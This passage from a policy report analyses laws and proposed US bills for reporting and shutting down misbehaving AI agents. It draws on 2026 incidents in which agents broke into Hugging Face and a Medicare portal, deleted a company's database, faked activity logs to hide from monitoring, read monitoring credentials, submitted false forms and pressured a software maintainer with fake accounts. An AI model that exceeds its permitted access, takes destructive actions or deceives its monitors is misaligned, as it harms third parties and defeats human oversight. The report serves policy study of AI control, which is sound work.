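The company therefore does not have to tell the Office of Emergency Services, although other laws, such as those on data breaches, might apply. This could change if the agent had also deleted its logs to hide the break-ins from the company's monitoring, since the company would then have to decide whether the deletion showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The state would probably learn of the case only if the company decided that it did, or if somebody else reported it.

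### Reports from the public and employees, and confidentiality

The Office of Emergency Services must also provide a way for members of the public to report critical safety incidents. One of the 40 suppliers could use this channel, but would have to explain why the break-in qualified. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Employees who work on these risks can report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, and their employer may not punish them for it. The law defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly for employees, so the theft of a model's weights counts if it damages property, even if nobody is injured.

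The legislature exempted incident reports from California's public records law because it judged that they could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The office and the attorney general can pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies.

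### No official can stop a model under SB 53

SB 53 gives no official the power to suspend, withdraw or shut down a model. The Office of Emergency Services can receive, review and pass on reports. The attorney general can ask a court to fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to report an incident, making a false or misleading statement about the risks of its models, or not following its own framework.

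Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not mention injunctions against a dangerous model. Its only injunctions protect employees from retaliation. California also has no permit to suspend, as it did in the Cruise case, because companies don't need the state's permission to release a model. Cities cannot create these powers themselves, because SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

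A company could be fined for failing to shut down a model if its published framework promised to do so in certain circumstances. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. KQED reports that, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain limits.

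SB 53's defenders see it mainly as a way to collect evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Ziosi (2026) writes that lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. The report adds that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

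### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires large developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have done. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed to remove this ban and bring the text close to SB 53. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to the incidents of 2026. Illinois has passed a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

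### SB 53 in its first year

The number of reports California received in 2026 does not appear to be public, and lawmakers have had little more information. At a hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

At the same hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. That makes sense for three of the four kinds of incident, since nobody was injured and there was no sign of damage near $1 billion.

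The fourth kind is less clear. The law excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, although KQED says the law expressly excludes this kind of test. In late August, after the hearing, outside researchers reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This looks like deception aimed at monitoring, so the decisive question is whether it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The office does not appear to have changed its view. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

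The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has learned of far more incidents by asking OpenAI directly. He sued the company in November 2026, and his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state's reading of the law is right, SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report most of these incidents.

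Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, as quoted in Johnson (2026), *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet tested these allegations.

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, probably because the older laws let Bonta ask for an injunction and SB 53 does not. A court could therefore still order OpenAI to change or stop its tests, but Bonta would have to persuade a judge first. He does not appear to have sought a fine under SB 53 by early December.

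In a separate complaint, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, says that OpenAI may have broken the law by releasing new models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Such a violation would be easier to prove than a failure to report an incident, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document.

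The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted such problems. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

By August 2026 OpenAI wanted a stronger law than SB 53, which the company had opposed before it passed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) mentions a law he signed in September on certifying independent organisations to review AI models for safety risks. The order told state agencies to develop new safety plans and revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

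## The agent incidents of 2026 and how they were stopped

In 2026, AI agents deleted a company's data, broke into computer systems and submitted fraudulent visa applications to a government. Five of these incidents did much to shift the debate from how companies report a misbehaving agent to how to stop one. No public authority appears to have used a legal power to stop the agent in any of the five.

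### PocketOS, April

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted its live database and all the backups stored with it. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, it was supposed to be doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the software for trying out changes. Some reports date the deletion to 25 April, but that is when the founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He wrote that it happened the previous afternoon.

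Nobody had a chance to interrupt the agent. It sent a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data, and Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation. The agent also had access to a credential that worked far beyond the staging environment. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed these arrangements more than the model. A stop button would have helped only if somebody had pressed it within nine seconds, but a confirmation step or a narrower credential could have prevented the loss.

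The outage lasted 30 hours and also disrupted PocketOS's customers, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore data within an hour of joining the online discussion of Crane's post (ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026)). PocketOS still expected to spend weeks rebuilding its records.

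There is no sign that anyone reported the deletion to an authority. The EU's duties for high-risk systems would probably not have covered it even if they had been in force, and neither would SB 53.

### The Australian Medicare portal, June

Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, an OpenAI agent broke into Services Australia's portal for Medicare statistics. Services Australia is the government agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

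OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another public body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

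OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. Nobody appears to have stopped the agent. It probably finished its work, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had kept its access to the portal.

The company then took another 29 days to tell the Australian government. At 2.42 am on 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia uses for tips from the public about security flaws. In the email, the company reported no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information. Staff first noticed the email at 2.12 pm the next day, during their daily check of the inbox, and they confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

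The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 24 September (SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026)).

A legal deadline could have shortened only part of this delay. If SB 53's 15-day limit had applied, Australia would have heard by 27 August. New York's 72-hour limit would have made that 15 August. But no reporting deadline could have started in June, because OpenAI did not yet know what its agent had done. A duty on companies would also not have shortened the nine-day delay within the Australian government.

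### Australia's response

Australia did not use any legal power against OpenAI in the weeks after the disclosure. Several Australian experts called for the company to be prosecuted. On 10 November a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

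That day the government announced that it would create an AI safety regulator. The regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach mandatory safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The regulator would mostly punish companies after something has gone wrong, and the announcement does not appear to include a power to order an agent or model stopped.

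The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review by its own agencies. Recommendation 3 is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents (Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026)). If that became law, a company might have to report an agent that misbehaved without hurting anyone, which neither SB 53 nor the EU's definition of a serious incident generally requires. But the recommendations create no duty and set no start date (EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026)). The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

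Another proposal is a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Under this offence, a prosecutor in the Medicare case would have had to show that OpenAI's precautions were unreasonable, but not that anybody there intended the breach.

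The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people qualified to test the models. The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, so it is hard to judge how well the plans match the problems.

### Hugging Face, July

In mid-July Hugging Face said that an autonomous AI system had broken into its systems and carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, but that it did not know which model was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI said that models it had been testing had carried out the attack (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)).

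The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also accessed credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. At the same time, they broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An agent with these credentials may be able to interfere with the monitoring that would otherwise detect it.

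Hugging Face closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected servers and changed its credentials. It found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets (*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*).

This ended the break-in, but OpenAI's agents kept running. On 19 July, after Hugging Face had announced the attack, the agents found a security flaw in a machine that their test environment ran on. Hugging Face could only lock them out of its own servers. It could not ask their developer to switch them off, because it did not know who the developer was. The exact time OpenAI stopped them does not appear to be public.

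The date of OpenAI's report to the EU's AI Office is not public either. No authority is known to have ordered the company to stop its tests. In a technical report, OpenAI announced tighter network controls, more monitoring of its models' reasoning and a more centralised response to incidents, among other changes. The company expects the stricter security to slow its research. Two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, two members of Congress introduced a bill that cites the incident and deals with shutting down AI systems.

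### The UK AI Security Institute's test, July

In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The Institute deliberately gave the model live internet access. It also ran the model without its cyber safeguards, as is common in such tests, so that they would not hide what it could do. On 4 August the Institute disclosed that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the internet (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)).

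The Institute's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, describes the model's behaviour in more detail. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The Institute says no harm resulted.

The Institute then replayed the scenario to see what would change the model's behaviour. In some runs it told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not make the model attack less often, although it often said that attacking would be harmful when the Institute asked it separately. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes it harder to know how they would behave outside a test.

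The replay matters for stopping agents because a warning in the instructions is the easiest safeguard for a company to add. If the shoe shop told its returns assistant that customers are real people, the assistant might well agree that it shouldn't leak their addresses and then leak them anyway. The Institute's finding concerns one model in one scenario, with its cyber safeguards off, so it doesn't show that such warnings never work. It does suggest that companies shouldn't rely on them instead of limiting what an agent can reach.

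This is the only one of the five incidents in which a public body ran the agent. The Institute needed no legal power to end the test, because it controlled the environment, just as the shoe shop controls its own account. How quickly the Institute noticed the model's actions and ended the run does not appear to be public.

### The visa applications, May to October

A model that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 visa applications through the public form on the US State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the department on 8 October. The department had not processed any of the applications, and an official said that nobody had hacked its systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

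Anthropic disclosed a similar incident on 9 October. On 18 July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not filling in forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026)).

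By the time Anthropic reported the visa applications, the activity had stopped. The company then decided on its own to turn off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. By early December it had revised its evaluation process (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026)).

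### The White House task force's first "action"

On 9 October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, responded to Anthropic's disclosure. In a statement to the news site Axios, they said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this process "is not optional". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), published by the news site Semafor, called the statement the task force's first "action".

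The action took the form of a press statement. It cites no law and does not define an incident, set a deadline in hours or name an office to receive reports. Axios noted that it also contains no penalty for companies that fail to report.

The statement cites as its basis the government's responsibility for national security and a memorandum of understanding that President Trump signed with leading AI companies in September. Trump has called the memorandum "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), a phrase that suggests a court could not enforce it.

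The task force adopted its charter only on 15 October, six days after the statement. Its members did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting, and one of its leaders, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, still had to build the system for companies to report incidents.

Some of the officials behind the statement have legal powers in their own jobs. Andrew Ferguson, for example, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. But the statement does not invoke these powers, so the "action" looks more like a public demand than an order. Companies may comply anyway, since they have good reasons to stay on friendly terms with the government. The statement also covers only reporting and repair, and does not call on Anthropic or anyone else to stop an agent.

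The US government had issued a binding order against an AI company four months earlier for a different reason. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of its latest Mythos and Fable models to every country and to all foreign nationals, wherever they were. He feared that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could get hold of them, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

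The research firm Gartner called this the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using (Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026)). Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT also cut off customers, but it targeted the chatbot rather than the underlying model.

The export order shows that the US government can act against a whole model very quickly if it can treat the matter as an export issue. Such an order would be a poor tool against a single agent, because it might not cover an agent that an American company runs on its own servers, and it would cut off thousands of customers whose agents had done nothing wrong.

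### Who can stop an agent today

In practice, the people who run a misbehaving agent can stop it, and the people whose systems it is using can lock it out. OpenAI and Anthropic could end their own test runs. PocketOS could cancel its agent's credential, but only if it noticed a problem before the agent used the credential. Hugging Face could block the agents from its servers. The shoe shop's bank could refuse to pay the assistant's false refunds.

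Some of the most effective safeguards were ordinary checks at the receiving end that nobody had designed with AI agents in mind. A spam filter caught the false police tip, and the visa applications had to be processed before they could have any effect. The PocketOS deletion went through because Railway's system had no such check.

A public authority normally has neither kind of control, so it has to know which company to send an order to. In the Medicare and visa cases, the agents appear to have finished weeks or months before any government heard of them, so an emergency order would have come too late. An order might have been useful in July, when OpenAI's agents kept running after the attack on Hugging Face became public. But until OpenAI came forward on 21 July, an authority would not have known where to send it.

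Detection was the main obstacle in several cases, and companies often found incidents only by going through old records. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside company's system during a test in January 2026. Anthropic missed the break-in when scanning about 141,000 transcripts of earlier tests, and found it only in August, while preparing material for outside investigators (SecurityWeek).

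These cases probably make companies look slower than they usually are, since an agent that an engineer stops after two minutes rarely makes the news. On the other hand, the public knows only about incidents that someone found.

### How long each step took

Each interval in the table runs from the agent's first harmful or unauthorised action. "Unknown" means no company or authority appears to have published the time. In the Medicare case, the time to official notice ends with OpenAI's email, which staff at Services Australia first saw a day later. In the visa case, the intervals start with the single application in May; the other 19 followed in August.

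| Incident | Start | Time to detection | Time to halt | Time until an authority knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database | 24 April | Unknown, but about a day at most | 9 seconds, when the agent finished | No report known |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | 54 days at most | Unknown; the agent probably finished by itself | 83 days |
| Hugging Face | July, exact day unknown | Unknown; Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI identified its own agents | Unknown; the agents were still active at OpenAI on 19 July | Unknown |
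| UK AI Security Institute's test | July, exact day unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Same as detection, because a government body ran the test |
| Visa applications | May, exact day unknown | About 4 to 5 months | Unknown, but before 8 October | About 4 to 5 months; at least a week after detection |

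## Bills in Congress for federal shutdown orders

The United States has no federal law written for shutting down a dangerous AI system. When the Commerce Department wanted to block foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, it had to rely on export controls. By December, members of Congress had proposed several bills that would let an official order a shutdown directly.

The AI Kill Switch Act deals almost entirely with shutdown. The other main proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, combine a power to stop models with rules on testing them.

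### Who is covered by the AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act*, H.R. 9917 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July 2026. The bill would give new powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), an agency within the department.

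The bill applies to a company that meets three conditions:

- It runs a "covered technology", or a system that contains one.
- It offers the technology to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

A covered technology is an AI system developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power, at current American cloud prices. The definition of an AI system includes tools that act autonomously, so agents count. In the shoe shop example, the AI company would be covered if it earned enough from its models, but the software firm that sells the returns assistant would not be.

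A threshold based on the price of computing power covers different models as prices change. If cloud computing became half as expensive, a model that took $150 million of computing power to train would count as a $75 million model and no longer be covered. California's SB 53 instead counts computing operations, which don't depend on price.

The revenue condition is also ambiguous. If "the technology" means one particular model, the law would not cover the maker of a model launched this year, because that model had no revenue last year. The drafters probably meant the company's large AI systems taken together.

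A company that only publishes its models for download may also fall outside the bill, because a download is not clearly "similar" to a hosted service. The Secretary could address these problems when updating both definitions by rule, which the bill requires within 90 days and then every year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

### What companies would have to be able to do

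Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to issue a rule that requires every covered company to be able to:

- stop inference, the process by which a trained model produces its output
- end users' access
- suspend access for an account, user or "use pattern" that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk
- shut the technology down

The power to suspend one account or user is narrower than any power in Article 79 of the EU's AI Act, where the narrowest order clearly allowed still covers a deployer's whole system. The risk can be a serious incident, a breach of the law or a breach of the company's terms of service.

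How precisely the power can be used depends on who holds the account. The AI company's customer is the software firm, not the shoe shop, so suspending that account could cut off several hundred shops. Suspending a "use pattern" might be narrower. For example, the AI company could perhaps block requests to pay refunds that match no order, if it could recognise them. The bill does not define "use pattern" or mention single running copies of an agent.

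When writing the rule, the Secretary must consider a graduated approach, in which a company can slow a model down, limit its computing power, disable one capability or move customers to a backup or an earlier version. A hospital whose scheduling software ran on a faulty model could then switch to last year's model instead of losing the software. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. But the Secretary only has to consider these things, so the final rule could leave them out.

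CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down. The binding rule would be due 90 days earlier, so companies might have to build the switch before they had any guidance on it.

### What counts as an incident

The bill defines a "covered incident" as any of these events:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
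- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The bill's examples of losing control include a system that disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting, changes its own safety restrictions, subverts its monitoring, or gains access to its own weights without permission.

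Only the second kind of incident has to involve harm. H.R. 9917 would require a report if an agent copied its own weights and did nothing else with them, whereas SB 53 usually would not.

The last category could be very broad. Suppose the returns assistant runs on a covered model and a fraudster tricks it into refunding boots nobody bought. This could count as an unintended goal, since neither the shop nor the software firm intended it, or as the assistant pursuing its intended goal badly. The bill's examples suggest more serious cases, but they follow the word "including" and do not limit the definition.

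H.R. 9917 would require a company to report a covered incident to the Secretary within 15 days of becoming aware of it. SB 53 sets the same deadline but has a shorter one for emergencies, which H.R. 9917 lacks.

### How the Homeland Security order would work

The Secretary could give an order after finding that a covered incident "has occurred", in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. It could require anything from the suspension of one account to a complete shutdown, and the company would have no right to a hearing first.

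Some descriptions of the bill make this power sound wider than it is. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, wrote that it would let the government shut down or restrict "risky" models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) was closer in referring to "certain emergency situations". The bill would not let the Secretary order a new model stopped if it had not yet misbehaved, even if CISA learned that it could explain how to make a nerve agent.

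The sponsors' press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), has the same problem. It presents the bill as addressing two incidents, one of them the June export order against Anthropic, for which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". But in June the government was worried about who might use the models' hacking skills. No model had sabotaged a shutdown, hidden anything or killed anyone. Unless something else had happened, H.R. 9917 would not have given the Secretary grounds for an order in that case either.

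After an order, the deadlines would run as follows.

| Step | Time limit | If the order comes at noon on 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| The company preserves evidence, notifies users and confirms that it has carried out the order | As soon as practicable | From 1 March |
| The company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order | By noon on 3 March |
| The Secretary decides | 5 days after the request | By 8 March |
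| The company goes to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | 60 days after the order | By 30 April |

The request does not pause the order, and it counts as refused if the Secretary does not reply within five days. The system could therefore stay off for a week without anyone but the Secretary reviewing the case. The bill does not specify whether the appeals court could suspend the order while it considers the case, though federal courts can normally do this.

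The order has no expiry date, and the Secretary has no express duty to lift it once the danger has passed. A company that had repaired its system would depend on the Secretary or the court to lift the order.

The evidence consists of the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic records of what the system did. Companies have to preserve it only once there is an order. A company that discovers an incident itself has up to 15 days to report it, and the bill does not prohibit it from overwriting the records during that time.

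CISA would then have to check that the company had obeyed, for example by inspecting its premises or examining its records. The Secretary would also have to report to Congress on each order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

### Penalties and the 30-day repair period

A company that ignores an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. For other violations, such as not having a working switch or not reporting an incident, the limit would be $2 million a day. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Secretary could also refer a case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to enforce the law, even before a violation occurs.

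One clause, which applies to the whole section, including emergency orders, could weaken all of this. A "technical defect" that leads to a violation does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. If the Secretary ordered a shutdown and the company found that its switch did not work, the company could argue that it had 30 days to repair the switch without paying a fine, while the system kept running. The wording allows that argument, though a court might reject it as contrary to the bill's purpose.

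### Whether the Hugging Face break-in would count

The other incident in Lieu's press release is the July break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test. The published text of the bill is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, and does not mention the break-in. The timing may explain why the bill fits the case so badly.

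An event is a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. The bill defines it as structured testing that simulates real conditions in a controlled environment and uses adversarial methods.

OpenAI could argue that the break-in does not count, because the exclusion covers "other structured testing" as well as red-teaming. The test might not qualify as red-teaming, which requires a controlled environment, because the agents got out. "Other structured testing" has no such condition. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that meets three requirements, so "other" structured testing must mean tests that fail at least one of them, such as a test in a badly controlled environment. On this reading, everything the agents did was part of a test, including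 what they did on Hugging Face's servers.

The Secretary could reply that the agents were outside the test as soon as they entered another company's systems. Engineers provoke bad behaviour in the laboratory to study it, and reporting each finding as an emergency would make little sense. That reason does not apply to the break-in at Hugging Face, which had never agreed to take part. Lieu's press release supports this view, since it presents the break-in as a problem that the bill solves, although a court would probably give it little weight.

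The Secretary's reading fits the bill's purpose better, but OpenAI's fits its wording at least as well. In an emergency the Secretary would have the advantage, because the order would apply during the legal dispute. Under the reporting duty, however, a company that reads the exclusion broadly would not report, and CISA might never learn that there was anything to dispute. Congress could resolve the ambiguity by limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

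If the break-in did count, hiding actions from monitoring would be the easiest category to prove, because outside researchers later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Loss of control would be harder to prove, because OpenAI had set the agents a hacking task and could argue that they pursued the intended goal against the wrong target.

### The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act

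On the same day as H.R. 9917, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors. According to the online analysis *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill took the part on oversight of the largest models from a seven-week-old, 269-page discussion draft.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, with the same thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage.

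An order can be provisional or final. A provisional order needs only a preliminary finding and lasts at most 45 days. If the danger is too close to allow the usual notice and chance to correct the problem, the Secretary can skip them but must explain in writing why there was no time. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide, and the government must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding based on the facts at that time.

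The courts would have a smaller role at first than under H.R. 9917. A company could not challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary had issued a final one, except by arguing that the law was unconstitutional. It could apply to the Secretary to lift an order, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days.

Under the July text, an order against a model would also cover later models trained substantially on its weights or outputs, unless the Secretary decides otherwise. A developer could not avoid the order by training a near-identical successor under a new name.

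The maximum fine is $10 million per violation per day, half the maximum in H.R. 9917, but anyone who wilfully violates an order could also go to prison for up to 10 years.

Some information would come from independent verification organisations, private bodies that the Commerce Department would license. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, such a body would have to refer a model to the Secretary within 72 hours of deciding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The only developers required to hire one would be those that, over the past three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI.

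The July bill would also have made the new procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so the government could no longer have used export law for that purpose. It would have blocked new state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports for the largest models. The revised version that Trahan published in November does not override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an analysis by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) for the newsletter Transformer.

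### The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and Anthropic's draft

The SAFE AI Act comes from Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even within the company. The Secretary of Commerce could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Jacobs also describes "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

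The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against others. Under that rule, Hugging Face might have been able to claim its losses from OpenAI, even without a government order.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would put the Trump administration's current practice into law. For example, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI first launched its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released them widely after the administration agreed in July.

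A licence would have given the government control over that launch, but it would give less control over an agent that starts to misbehave after approval or one that a company runs only inside its own laboratory.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill among lawmakers, and Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October. The draft reportedly uses the threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market.

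| Proposal | Who may order what | Trigger | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security can order anything from suspending one account to a full shutdown | A covered incident has occurred, in most cases even without harm | At once, with no hearing first |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use | Imminent risk of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | At once if the risk leaves no time for notice; otherwise after notice and a chance to correct the problem |
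| FRONTIER Act, revised text | The Commerce Department can block dangerous models | Danger, but without binding federal safety standards to measure it against | As in July, if the revision kept those steps |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The Secretary of Commerce can halt a model in an emergency or block its release | Serious and immediate danger for a halt; unacceptable danger for blocking a release | Emergency orders almost as soon as the law passes; most other measures after 18 months |
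| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department can refuse to approve a model | The developer wants to release an advanced model | Before release |
| Anthropic's draft | Weaker federal powers than in the July FRONTIER Act, according to Hashim | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | Unclear |

### The case for narrow triggers

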